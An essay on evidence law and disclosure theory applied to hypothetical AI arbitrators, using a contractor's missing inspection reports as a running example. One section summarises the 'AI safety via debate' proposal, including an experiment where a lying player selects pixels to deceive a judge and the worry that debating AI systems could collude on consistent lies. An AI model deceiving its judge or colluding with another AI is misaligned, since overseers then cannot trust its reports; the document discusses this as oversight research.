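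Nance also argues that much of what courts call inference is a penalty. When both sides could produce a witness and the court draws the inference against the side with easier access, it is pressing that side to call the witness, not estimating what the witness would have said. He thinks the court should set the amount of pressure openly. For the maintenance log that the contractor probably never had, inference alone raised the probability of a defect from 50% to 54%. A court that wants contractors to produce their logs more often can fine those who don't and leave the estimate at 54%, instead of claiming it is 75%.

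However, to impose a fine, the court must normally find that the party hid something, which is a serious accusation and may be false. An adverse inference or a ruling that the evidence is insufficient puts pressure on a party while leaving open the possibility that it did nothing wrong.

### If one AI system is both judge and jury

Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, goes further and argues that courts should radically curtail inviting jurors to draw inferences from evidence tampering. He objects that the inferences are ambiguous and can prejudice the jury and, more importantly, that they involve jurors in policing the parties' pretrial conduct, which is the judge's job. Judges can use issue preclusion and monetary awards instead, and Nance (2011), in *Evidentiary Foul Play*, adds dismissals and default judgments. His book *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) builds a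 general theory on the same division of labour. As *Choice* magazine's review (2016) summarises it, the fact-finder assesses the balance of the evidence and the court manages its weight.

An AI arbitrator has no jury, so this argument may not fully apply to it. Nance prefers judges for this task partly because of their training, and partly because they can discuss a gap in the evidence with the parties and get it filled, which jurors cannot easily do. His 1991 article adds that judges are better at assessing excuses for missing evidence and at setting penalties with future cases in mind. These are reasons to choose an adjudicator with certain abilities, and a single AI system might have them. It can question the parties before it rules, if its designers let it. A system that decides thousands of similar disputes could also apply penalties more consistently than any jury. It is less clear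 whether it can tell a good excuse from a bad one.

Human judges who sit without a jury already do both jobs. Nance notes that such a judge can warn a party that, without a satisfactory explanation, the judge intends to draw an adverse inference. An AI arbitrator could give the same warning with almost no effort, and the contractor could then produce the reports or explain what happened to them.

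The worry about prejudice is harder to dismiss, because a system that has just decided that the contractor hid seven reports must then decide whether the work is defective, with nothing separating the two decisions. Its designers could partly separate them by running the model twice. The first run would decide whether the record is complete and impose any penalty. The second would see only the repaired record and decide the merits.

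That arrangement works better with fines than with issue preclusion. Nance describes the "surreal exercise" of a fact-finder who must assume negligence against the evidence and then work out what losses the imaginary negligence caused. A second run that had to assume a defect would face the same problem. If the contractor flatly refuses to hand over the reports, a default judgment on the whole claim may be better, because it openly penalises the refusal and makes no finding about the work.

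### When the record stays thin or contradictory

Some gaps in the record cannot be filled, and even a complete record can support either side. As Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, a judge may not answer *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear", and so must decide such cases by who bears the burden of proof.

Declining to rule would not be neutral. If a customer claims $30,000 from a contractor and the arbitrator declines to decide, the contractor keeps the money just as if it had won. The customer has no ruling to challenge, and the contractor may face the same claim again next year. Applying the burden of proof may also leave the money with the contractor, but it ends the dispute under a rule that both sides could have known beforehand.

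The adjudicator has to recognise that a fact is unproven before applying the burden of proof. Linna and Linna doubt that language models do this reliably, because the models' stated confidence often exceeds their accuracy. An AI judge that picks whichever story looks more likely whenever the evidence is insufficient never applies the burden of proof.

In the inspection case, the result depends on what happens to the missing reports:

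| What happens to the other seven reports | What the adjudicator does | Who wins at "more likely than not" |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor produces them, and eight of the ten are passes | Weighs all ten and puts the probability of a defect at 3% | Contractor |
| The contractor produces them, and six of the ten are passes | Weighs all ten and puts the probability at 56% | Customer |
| A fire destroyed seven of the ten at random | Excuses the gap, treats the three passes as a random draw and puts the probability at 11% | Contractor |
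| The contractor has them and refuses to produce them | Treats the defect as established or enters a default judgment | Customer |
| The customer could have obtained them and never tried | May let the gap stand, with the probability at 45% | Contractor |

The second row shows the contradictory record. No further reports exist, so the adjudicator has nobody to penalise, and the customer wins narrowly. Under a standard of 0.75, the customer would lose.

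The last row reflects what Nance calls the adversarial privilege, under which a party generally need not help an opponent who neglected reasonable means of getting the evidence. He thinks it is arguable whether the privilege also covers evidence that the opponent had no way to get. If it doesn't, the last row should not apply to a customer in a documents-only arbitration who has no right to request anything.

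### Why burdens fall where they do

The most obvious reason to put a burden on the contractor is that he has the reports. Courts already shift the burden of production for this reason. Nance's example is *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, often because only the defendant can get further evidence of what went wrong. Hay and Spier (1997) also observe that a well-placed burden can minimise what the parties spend on gathering evidence. The contractor can email seven reports in a minute, while the customer might have to pay for a new inspection.

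However, access to evidence is a poor general explanation of the burden of persuasion. Claimants routinely have to prove what defendants did and even intended, though defendants know this best. In *Civility and the Burden of Proof*, Nance (1994) offers another explanation. He thinks people are too ready to assume the worst about one another's motives and conduct. Under his principle of civility, the law presumes that people comply with serious social norms, so whoever alleges a violation has to prove it.

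Civility is a reason to put the burden on the customer, who is accusing the contractor of bad work, but the contractor's access to the evidence is a reason to shift it. The adjudicator can leave the burden of persuasion with the customer and still require the contractor to produce the inspection reports.

### Stein's stricter requirement

In *Foundations of Evidence Law* (2005), Stein also wants more than a favourable probability. Under his principle of maximal individualisation, the fact-finder should receive all the evidence specific to the case and rely only on evidence that was open to individual testing and passed.

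In the standard illustration, a bus injures somebody on a road where the Blue Bus company runs most of the buses. On this evidence alone, Blue Bus probably owned the bus, but Stein would dismiss the victim's claim against the company even if the victim could not have found any other evidence.

Nance objects that this view allows no excuse for missing evidence. He thinks people resist a verdict against Blue Bus because they don't believe that no better evidence existed. If they are right, the victim should lose for failing to look for it, but if nothing else was available, it is hard to see what the victim did wrong. Nance also finds it unclear whether Stein would ever allow a claimant to win on circumstantial evidence alone. He argues that under Stein's theory, a stranger's alibi testimony could block a criminal conviction unless the prosecution specifically refuted it, even if the other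 evidence was strong.

Suppose the customer's only evidence before an AI arbitrator is that 60% of this contractor's past jobs were defective. Stein would not allow a ruling for the customer on that figure. An arbitrator who followed Nance would ask why nobody had inspected this job, and could accept the figure if an inspection had become impossible. Nance's approach is fairer to a customer who is not at fault for the missing inspection, but it requires the arbitrator to judge excuses. Stein's stricter rule avoids some of those judgments but rejects claims that are probably true.

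### Comparing explanations instead

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's theory of relative plausibility holds that fact-finders compare the parties' explanations and choose the more plausible one, rather than calculate probabilities. Stein has since joined Allen in defending the theory, according to Schachtman Law's critical blog post *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025).

Nance notes that Allen endorses full disclosure between the parties and even adverse inferences, although an adjudicator who only ranked the two stories on offer might see no reason to ask for more evidence. Nance adds that anyone comparing two explanations has an interest in information that would help to tell them apart.

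Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies to Allen and Pardo that the two approaches are compatible. If judgments of plausibility meet some basic requirements of consistency, the relative plausibility of two explanations is simply their posterior odds. Allen and Pardo count gaps in the evidence against an explanation, and Lazic suggests a way to represent such gaps in the mathematics:

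adjusted likelihood ratio = (likelihood ratio)^c, with c above 0 and at most 1.

A complete record has c = 1, and a less complete one has a smaller c. With even prior odds and a likelihood ratio of 8 in the customer's favour, the probability of a defect is 89%. If c is 0.5, the adjusted ratio is about 2.8 and the probability falls to 74%, just below a standard of 75%.

Lazic concedes that choosing c may be difficult. A bigger problem is that in an ordinary civil case with even prior odds, the discount never changes the winner, because a ratio above 1 stays above 1 whatever the value of c. The formula also gives the same answer whether the contractor shredded the seven reports or lost them in a flood. It might be a sensible way to express caution about a gap that nobody can fill, but the adjudicator can't use it to decide whether to ask for the reports or whom to penalise. The dispute over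 relative plausibility therefore changes little about what an adjudicator should do when evidence is missing.

### How complete is complete enough?

Critics of evidential weight can fairly object that there is no agreed way to measure it. *The Burdens of Proof* acknowledges significant disagreement among theorists about what lessons to draw from the idea. Counting documents doesn't work, because a thousand delivery notes may add less than one inspection report. *Weight of Evidence* ties the concept to policy choices about how much accuracy matters in litigation, so a purely technical measure is unlikely to settle the question.

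An adjudicator can often rely on a rougher test, asking whether it can name an item that a party could readily produce and that might change the ruling. In the inspection case, the same three passing reports make a much less adequate record if the contractor picked any three passes it could find than if a neutral person drew the three reports at random. The chance that the other seven reports would reverse a ruling in the contractor's favour is 49% in the first case and 11% in the second.

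Nance also warns against requiring investigations whose cost is out of proportion to the claim. Reading all ten reports cuts the chance of a wrong ruling from 45% to about 10%. If a wrong ruling costs $30,000, the seven reports are worth nearly $11,000, which easily justifies the effort of emailing them. These figures would not justify a $30,000 survey of the whole building.

The test depends on the adjudicator knowing that the reports exist. If the contractor had never mentioned that there were ten inspections, the adjudicator could have sincerely judged the record complete. Neither Nance's standard of weight nor Stein's stricter principle solves this problem.

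### Making concealment unprofitable

Another objection is that a burden of proof gives the opposing party a reason to hide evidence. The customer must prove a defect, so the contractor gains by withholding reports that might show one. An order to produce the reports does not remove this incentive, because a contractor that is caught and has to hand them over is no worse off than one that submitted them at the start.

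Nance makes the general point that parties discount a penalty by the chance of escaping it. Suppose that a contractor with defective work will lose a $30,000 claim if all ten reports are in the record, and will win if nobody notices that seven are missing. Hiding them stops being profitable only if

penalty when caught > amount at stake × (chance of escaping notice ÷ chance of being caught).

On top of losing the claim, the penalty must exceed $30,000 if the adjudicator notices the concealment half the time, and $90,000 if it notices a quarter of the time. Fines that large would ruin a contractor that had honestly lost its reports and could not prove it. Nance also insists that a court may punish concealment only under a scheme of sanctions it announced beforehand.

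It would be better to raise the chance of noticing. If that chance is nine in ten, a penalty of about $3,300 is enough. The customer may well be the person best placed to notice, since they may have let the inspector in ten times.

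## The view that the opponent will supply what is missing

A customer who let the inspector in ten times can notice that seven reports are missing and, if they kept copies, submit them. People who rely on the opponent think this usually solves the problem. In their view, the adjudicator does not have to interpret the contractor's silence or run its own search, because the customer will most want to submit whatever the contractor most wants to leave out.

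### How a trusting reader can still be right

In the rating game, only the contractor had the certificate with the building's rating from 1 to 5, and the reader learned the rating only by assuming the worst about silence. Now suppose the customer also has a copy and wants the reader's estimate to be low. The reader is trusting and guesses 3 unless somebody shows the certificate. The contractor shows it if the rating is 4 or 5, and the customer shows it if the rating is 1 or 2. If the rating is 3, neither gains by showing it, but the guess is already correct. The reader would also reach the correct rating from any other starting guess.

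Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition between the parties supplies the missing information. A sophisticated reader who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition, because scepticism is enough. For a naive or poorly informed reader, competition is not generally sufficient, but it is if the parties' interests are opposed enough that, for every false conclusion, some informed party wants to refute it and can.

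The assumption that the opponent can supply what is missing is demanding. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) note in their survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* that Milgrom and Roberts assumed complete provability, meaning that the parties can prove any true fact. Vaccari (2023) adds that the parties must be effectively deterred from misreporting.

The evidence can be much weaker if the opponent knows the truth. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an example, based on work by Lipman and Seppi (1995), in which two lawyers know the true amount of damages but only the defendant's lawyer has any documents. Each document only rules out one false figure, and the lawyer may show only one document. The claimant's lawyer names a figure first. The judge accepts it unless the defendant's lawyer disproves it, and then accepts the defendant's figure instead. If the claimant's lawyer exaggerates,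 the defendant's lawyer will disprove the figure and substitute a lower one. Nobody can disprove the true figure, so the claimant's lawyer names it and the judge learns the exact damages.

### Adjudicators who forget that the parties chose the evidence

Parties often have to pay for their evidence and can stop once they have what they need. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled litigants who pay to produce statistical evidence and show a jury only part of it. The jury starts out biased and treats what it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

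A simplified calculation shows how two errors can cancel out. Suppose that a new inspection costs $1,000 and that 60% of inspections of this building find a fault. The customer submits only failures and the contractor submits only passes. The adjudicator awards the customer a share of $30,000 equal to the share of failures in the record. On average, the customer pays $1,000/0.6, or about $1,667, to find a failure, and the contractor pays $1,000/0.4, or $2,500, to find a pass. With F failures and P passes in the record,

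value of one more failure to the customer = $30,000 × P/(F + P)²

value of one more pass to the contractor = $30,000 × F/(F + P)².

Each side buys inspections until one more report costs as much as it is worth. Setting each value equal to its cost and dividing one equation by the other gives F/P = 0.6/0.4, so 60% of the reports in the record are failures, which matches the true rate. Failures are cheaper to find when the work is poor, so the customer finds more of them.

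A moderate bias makes no difference. If the adjudicator starts as though it had already seen two passes, the contractor buys two fewer. But if it starts as though it had seen five, the contractor buys none, and the adjudicator puts the share of failures at only 47%. This is why both litigants have to choose to produce evidence.

The result is also expensive. Each side in this example spends $7,200, so together they spend nearly half of the $30,000 in dispute. The economist Gordon Tullock criticised the adversary system for this kind of waste. Zywicki, in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, reviews the theory and the empirical studies and finds this criticism stronger than Tullock's attack on judge-made law.

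### Advocates against a neutral investigator

The obvious alternative to relying on the opponent is a neutral investigation. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates with one who hears both sides. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can then allocate the burden of proof effectively.

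Suppose that sound and defective work are equally likely, that a contractor with sound work can prove it with probability 0.9, and that a customer with defective work can prove it with probability 0.1. If neither side proves anything, the adjudicator rules against the contractor, who would probably have had proof if the work were sound. This ruling is wrong only when the work is sound and the contractor has no proof, which happens in 5% of cases. A neutral investigator who finds proof half the time, the average of the two parties' chances, has to guess in the other half and is wrong in 25% of all cases. If the adjudicator instead ruled against the customer when neither side proved anything, it would be wrong in 45%.

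The customer contributes very little in this example. Nearly all the benefit comes from interpreting the contractor's silence, which requires the adjudicator to know which side is better informed. In the earlier working paper, Shin (1996) attributes the advantage to increasing returns. The better informed a party already is, the more valuable further improvements in its information become, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

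Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, offer a different argument based on effort. In their model, searching takes effort, nobody can observe how hard an investigator searches, and the investigator's pay can depend only on the ruling. Suppose a single investigator earns a bonus for evidence that changes the ruling. Once it has found a defect, it has no reason to look for signs of sound work, because finding both would leave the ruling unchanged and lose it the bonus. Two advocates with opposite goals do not have this conflict. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that this model lets the decision-maker commit to paying the agents according to the outcome. The argument is weaker for an AI investigator that searches both sides thoroughly without a bonus.

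Neither an adversarial nor an inquisitorial regime always does better. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against an investigator's neutrality. In their model, the adversarial court relies on the most favourable evidence from each side, while the investigator uses the average of a sample.

### Debate between AI systems

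In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using competition to supervise AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. In a debate, two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which one said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, without an opponent.

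The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply supplies a fact that the other side had left out.

An opponent can also direct the judge to the one item worth checking. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, but the same procedure would work for ten thousand invoices. The contractor states the total for all the invoices and for each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and the customer says which. The contractor then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process until, after about 14 rounds, they are arguing about a single invoice, which is all the judge has to read.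 In theory, a judge with limited computing power could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Inspection reports fit this procedure less neatly. No single report refutes the claim that the work is probably sound, because the answer depends on adding up many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence, but say this needs testing.

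Debate also differs from a trial because the systems may choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both systems to argue honestly. A contractor whose work is defective has no such choice, because its side in the contract dispute is already fixed.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran an experiment that is an unusually pure case of selective disclosure. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two players saw an image that the judge could not see. One was assigned to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. The players could not alter a pixel, but they could choose the ones most likely to persuade the judge.

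The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was naive in much the same way as Froeb and Kobayashi's jury, since it did not account for interested players having chosen the pixels it was shown. The players were search programs that tried thousands of possible continuations before each move.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's win rate if the liar may change its answer | Honest player's win rate if both answers are fixed at the start |
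|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The main result, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, is a real success for the honest player, but the two figures measure different tasks. On random pixels, the judge had to pick one digit out of ten. In the debate with fixed answers, it had to choose between only two, so guessing would be right half the time. The debate was harder for the honest player in another respect, because Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

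The results from games where the liar could change its answer make a fairer comparison, because the judge again chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice was a win for the liar. Forcing the liar to commit to one answer made a large difference. Without that commitment, accuracy still rose, but only from 59.4% to 74.4%. With four pixels and the first move, the honest player won 51.0% of the time, barely more than the judge's 48.2% accuracy on random pixels.

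Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the writing. To prove that a digit was not an 8, the honest player would have needed to show a blank spot where an 8 has a line. A customer who can submit only existing documents has similar trouble proving that an inspection never took place.

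The experiment does not test debate in language, because nobody could misdescribe a pixel or explain it away. Irving and colleagues described debate in natural language only as a proposal, though researchers have since tried it with language models. Irving and colleagues did play an informal game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and they found it very hard to lie. Each player could reveal one pixel, so a player who lied about a pixel's colour risked being exposed if the other player revealed it.

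The larger gap is that neither player had private evidence. Both saw the whole image, and either could reveal any pixel the rules allowed. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also did not test a single player choosing all six pixels, which would have shown how much harm selection does without an opponent.

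### The ten inspections, with and without copies

Suppose six of the ten inspections passed, so the probability of a defect given the full record is 56%. Suppose also that the adjudicator naively treats whatever it sees as a random sample.

If the customer has copies of the failed reports, submitting only three passes helps the contractor only briefly. The three passes lower the probability of a defect to 11%, but the customer replies with the four failures, which raise it to 91%. The contractor then needs to submit its other three passes, which bring the probability to 56%. The adjudicator now has all ten reports without having ordered either party to produce them or drawn any inference from silence.

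The parties can still disagree about what the ten reports mean. In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) study a court that has all the evidence but has to choose between the two sides' interpretations. If the court can rank the interpretations perfectly by how well they fit the evidence, both sides offer the best-fitting one, because an exaggerated one would lose to a more accurate rival. If the court makes mistakes, both sides exaggerate, since a more extreme interpretation wins less often but gains its side more when it wins. This can bias decisions towards the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing the interpretations, or as the evidence grows.

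If only the contractor has the reports, the customer is as eager as before to prove the defect but has nothing to submit in answer to the contractor's three passes. The naive adjudicator leaves the probability of a defect at 11% and wrongly rules for the contractor. Allowing for how the contractor chose the passes would raise it only to 45%, and the customer would still lose.

The customer may still know something useful. They can tell the adjudicator that there were ten inspections, which gives it grounds to order disclosure of the rest or to hold the silence against the contractor. If the inspector told them the results, they can use the method from Lipman and Seppi's example and claim that exactly six inspections passed. The contractor could disprove that by submitting a seventh pass, if it had one.

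This method is seriously risky for a customer who is guessing. Suppose they claim that only three inspections passed when five did. The contractor submits a fourth pass, which disproves the claim, and the adjudicator then accepts whatever the contractor says about the rest. The customer loses, even though the full record would have put the probability of a defect at 88%.

### Secrets that both sides want to keep

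Competition brings out only the facts that at least one side wants the adjudicator to know. Suppose the customer asked the contractor to leave out a legally required fire barrier to save money, and the contractor agreed. They disagree about who owes whom $30,000, but neither mentions the missing barrier because both would be in trouble if it came up. The adjudicator may then order payment for a building that nobody should occupy. Irving and colleagues have a similar worry about debate between AI systems, which is that the systems could collude on consistent lies if designers tried to reward both for seeming honest. Their proposal therefore depends on one side losing whenever the other wins.

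If either party can veto disclosure, evidence can stay hidden even when the parties disagree completely. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Onuchic and Ramos (2025) in which two members of a team must both agree before anyone sees their results. If a confidentiality clause let either the customer or the contractor block disclosure of a joint survey, the survey would probably never reach the adjudicator, because whatever it showed about the money would hurt one of them, and that party would refuse.

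### Unequal resources and equal page limits

Competition also produces a misleading record when one side finds it harder to gather evidence. In the calculation with $1,000 inspections, suppose the customer pays $2,000 for each one while the contractor still pays $1,000. Failures then make up 43% of the record, although the true rate is 60%. The naive adjudicator cannot tell whether the record contains fewer failures because inspections cost the customer more or because there were fewer defects.

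*Information gatekeepers* models two adversaries who pay for public information to influence a decision-maker. When searching becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less evidence and the other gathers more. In a laboratory version of the game, people behaved much as the theory predicted, though they made mistakes about 15% of the time.

Irving and colleagues also require debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other cannot refute. AI developers can meet this requirement by using the same model on both sides, but an arbitrator usually cannot make a homeowner as strong an opponent as a large construction company.

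Giving both sides equal space does not guarantee a fair record either. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which one in five observations is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and the other shows an equal number of 4s, the average on display is 6.5. A reader who takes that figure at face value overestimates the true average because the rare 9s make up half the record.

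A limit of three reports per side would do the same in the inspection case. The full record has seven passes and three failures, so the probability of a defect is 17% and the contractor should win. Under the limit, the naive adjudicator sees three passes and three failures, puts the probability at 77% and rules for the customer. To remedy this, Cao and Sun would assign each item its own weight before anybody knows the results, and cancel that weight if its owner withholds the item.

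## The view that the decision rule should be fixed in advance

Cao and Sun would settle how much each item counts before anyone knows the results. People who want the decision rule fixed in advance extend this idea to the whole adjudication. Parties choose what to submit by predicting how the adjudicator will react. So on this view, the adjudicator should choose how to react based on what that will lead parties to submit, and not only draw the best inference from what it receives.

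Suppose the adjudicator knows there were ten inspections and announces at the start that the contractor will win only if it submits seven passing reports. A contractor with seven or more passes submits them, and every other contractor loses. An adjudicator who read all ten reports would also require seven passes, so the announced rule gives the same verdicts as a complete record without ordering anyone to produce one. The rule is wrong in about 9% of cases, compared with about 42% for a rule that accepted any three passes. The adjudicator also no longer has to guess whether this contractor submits every passing report it has or stops at three.

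A human arbitrator can announce the seven-pass rule too, but may relent when a sympathetic contractor presents only six passes. The operator of an AI adjudicator can freeze the model and its instructions, publish both, and apply them to thousands of disputes. This commitment can still fail, because a human who reviews the AI system's rulings may relent, and a model update can change how the system applies the same instructions.

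### One certificate out of two

Economists study this kind of choice as mechanism design, working out which rules lead self-interested people to behave as the designer wants. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treated a debate as a way to get information from two informed debaters, and looked for the rules that make the listener most likely to reach the right conclusion.

Their later *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) has a single speaker, who always wants the listener to say yes, and a listener who can check only one of two facts. In one example, each fact has a value from 1 to 5. Suppose these are ratings for a building's wiring and plumbing, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. The building deserves approval if its ratings add up to at least 7. The contractor knows both ratings, but the adjudicator has time to verify only one.

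An adjudicator who forgot that the contractor chose which certificate to show would approve a building when shown a 4 for wiring, because three of the five possible buildings with that score deserve approval. Under the same reasoning, every contractor with a 4 or a 5 for either wiring or plumbing would get approval, including six whose buildings do not deserve it, such as one with a 4 for wiring and a 1 for plumbing.

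The best rule is to demand a 5. This rule makes five mistakes instead of six. It wrongly approves the two buildings with a 5 and a 1, and wrongly refuses the three buildings with either two 4s or a 4 and a 3.

No rule can do better, for a reason that Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. A building with two 4s deserves approval, while the two buildings with one 4 and one 1 do not. If the adjudicator approves the first building because of its wiring, the contractor with good wiring and bad plumbing can present the same certificate and be approved too. If it relies on the plumbing instead, the other bad building is approved. Refusing the first building is also a mistake. Any rule therefore makes at least one mistake among these three buildings, which form an L on the grid of ratings. The grid contains five such groups that do not overlap, so every rule makes at least five mistakes.

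The three refusals hurt good contractors. A contractor with two 4s has a better building than one with a 5 and a 1, but loses because a worse contractor could match either of its certificates.

### When an announcement gains nothing

The adjudicator in this example would have no reason to break its promise. Seven of the nine buildings with a 5 deserve approval, so it would still want to approve a building after seeing a 5. Only three of the seven buildings whose best rating is a 4 deserve approval, so it would still want to reject those. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every finite problem of this kind has an optimal rule that is credible, meaning that if the party responds to the rule in a suitable way, the adjudicator will want to follow it even if it isn't bound to.

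That result is a problem for the design view, because a clever adjudicator might do the same thing without committing to a rule in advance. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) generalizes this challenge. It compares an adjudicator that announces its rewards before seeing any evidence with one that decides afterwards, and finds conditions under which both reach the same outcome.

In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have positive evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have negative evidence and are worth 30. If the dean decides afterwards, professors with positive evidence show it and get 90. Those with negative evidence keep quiet and mix with those who have none. The dean pays everybody in this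 silent group its average value:

(50% × 60 + 25% × 30) ÷ 75% = 50.

Announcing a pay scale first would not help the dean. To make professors reveal negative evidence, the dean would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with negative evidence are worth less than those with no evidence. If the dean paid professors with negative evidence more, the dean could always reduce the errors by lowering the higher salary or raising the lower one until the two were equal. The best equal salary is 50, which the dean would have paid without any announcement.

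The theorem assumes that a party can reveal all its evidence and wants the highest possible award whatever it knows. If one party can pass for a second by withholding evidence, and the second can pass for a third, the first must be able to pass for the third too. Whatever the adjudicator believes, it must have one best award and like other awards less the further they are from it. The theorem also assumes that a party reveals everything when hiding evidence gains it nothing, which Hart and colleagues call truth-leaning.

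The contractor's case is similar. Suppose that fires destroyed a random seven of the ten reports for some contractors, and that nobody can prove whether a particular contractor had a fire. The seven-pass rule makes fewer mistakes than the three-pass rule unless more than about 59% of contractors had a fire. Now suppose that the adjudicator announced no rule, received three passes and worked out the probability of a defect, knowing that any contractor with seven passes would have shown them. It would start ruling for the contractor once the share of contractors who had fires passed the same 59%.

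An announcement can still usefully tell parties what to expect. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang 2020) describes a prosecutor who never presents evidence because the jury always acquits, and a jury that always acquits because it never sees evidence. Neither gains by changing alone, and standard theory doesn't exclude this outcome. Truth-leaning is meant to exclude such cases, and Hart and colleagues think the law's commitments can only select the truth-leaning outcome. This selection is fairly important if parties would otherwise be unsure how a new kind of adjudicator will treat their evidence.

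Jiang also shows that truth-leaning can fail when the adjudicator must choose between a few verdicts. Suppose an aircraft design is equally likely to be good or bad, and the maker of a bad design has proof of a fault two-thirds of the time. The regulator approves a design only if the probability that it is good is above two-thirds. If makers disclosed every fault they could prove, silence would raise that probability to 75%, the regulator would approve, and makers would start hiding faults. If they all hid them, silence would leave the probability at 50% and the regulator would reject. Makers would then gain nothing by hiding faults, so truth-leaning makers would disclose them again. There is therefore no truth-leaning equilibrium. Committing to a rule in advance would not help this regulator either, because any chance of approval it offered to silent makers would also go to those hiding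 faults, and the harm from approving bad designs would outweigh the benefit of approving good ones.

### Penalties harsher than the evidence warrants

Lawyers often defend adverse inferences as deterrence. If silence hurts a party more than the worst document would, the party has no reason to hide the document. The dean can test this by paying silent professors only 30, as though they all had negative evidence. The errors below are squared differences between each professor's salary and the salary the professor's own evidence supports, averaged over all professors.

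| Salary for showing nothing | What it assumes about silence | Do professors gain by hiding negative evidence? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nobody is hiding anything | Yes | 225 |
| 50 | Silence means what it usually means | Yes | 150 |
| 30 | Everybody is hiding something | No | 450 |

The harsh rule gets professors to reveal all their negative evidence, but it triples the error because it underpays the half who had nothing to show. Ignoring silence is also inaccurate, though less so. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should allow adverse inferences from silence rather than commit to disallowing them. Their model measures only accuracy, so it leaves out other reasons for a right to silence, such as protection from coerced confessions.

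A harsh rule is easier to defend if it changes what evidence exists. Hart and colleagues take each party's evidence as given, but a contractor decides whether to keep its logs. A professor might likewise have to decide whether to keep records before knowing if they will be positive or negative, with both equally likely. If professors who show no records get 50, keeping records adds 20 on average, because a professor with records gets 90 or 50 and one without gets 50. If professors who show no records get 30, keeping records adds 30 on average. The harsh rule could therefore lead more professors to keep records. To bring the error below 150, it would have to reduce the share of professors without records from a half to less than one in six. That might be realistic for inspection reports that a contractor can store for almost nothing, but not for conversations that nobody wrote down.

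Even then, a contractor with sound work and no records loses. If 10% of contractors had lost their reports in a fire and could not prove it, the seven-pass rule would be wrong in about 13% of all cases instead of 9%. But if the adjudicator excused anyone who merely claimed a fire, many contractors would soon make false claims.

Commitment may be more useful for promising leniency than for threatening severity. *Evidence Games* (Osun and Ozbay, 2021) reports an experiment on a simple version of the game in which commitment had value, contrary to the theory. Osun and Ozbay's explanation is that some people dislike lying enough to show negative evidence even when it lowers their reward, and that an adjudicator can design its rewards around this. In the experiment, commitment raised the informed party's overall reward and made the evaluations more accurate.

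In the dean example, suppose that professors will show negative evidence if honesty costs them no more than 10. A dean who decides afterwards pays 30 for negative evidence and at least 50 for silence, so professors hide negative evidence. A dean who can commit in advance should promise about 43 for negative evidence and 53 for silence. Professors with negative evidence then show it, and the average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. The promise must be binding, because a dean who has seen the negative evidence would prefer to pay 30. Companies represented by lawyers or AI agents may not dislike concealment as much as the people in an experiment did.

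Commitment can also help when a party does not simply want the largest award. In a variant by Hart and colleagues, half of the professors have no evidence and the other half have negative evidence. Those with negative evidence want a salary near 50, because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. The dean can commit in advance to paying 30 for negative evidence and 75 for silence. Professors with negative evidence prefer 30 to 75, so they reveal it. Without commitment, nobody reveals anything and everybody gets 45.

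### Nines and fours

Cao and Sun instead fix in advance how much influence each item can have. Their population had one 9 for every four 4s, so the true mean was 5. When one advocate showed 9s to raise the reader's estimate and the other showed as many 4s to lower it, the estimate was 6.5.

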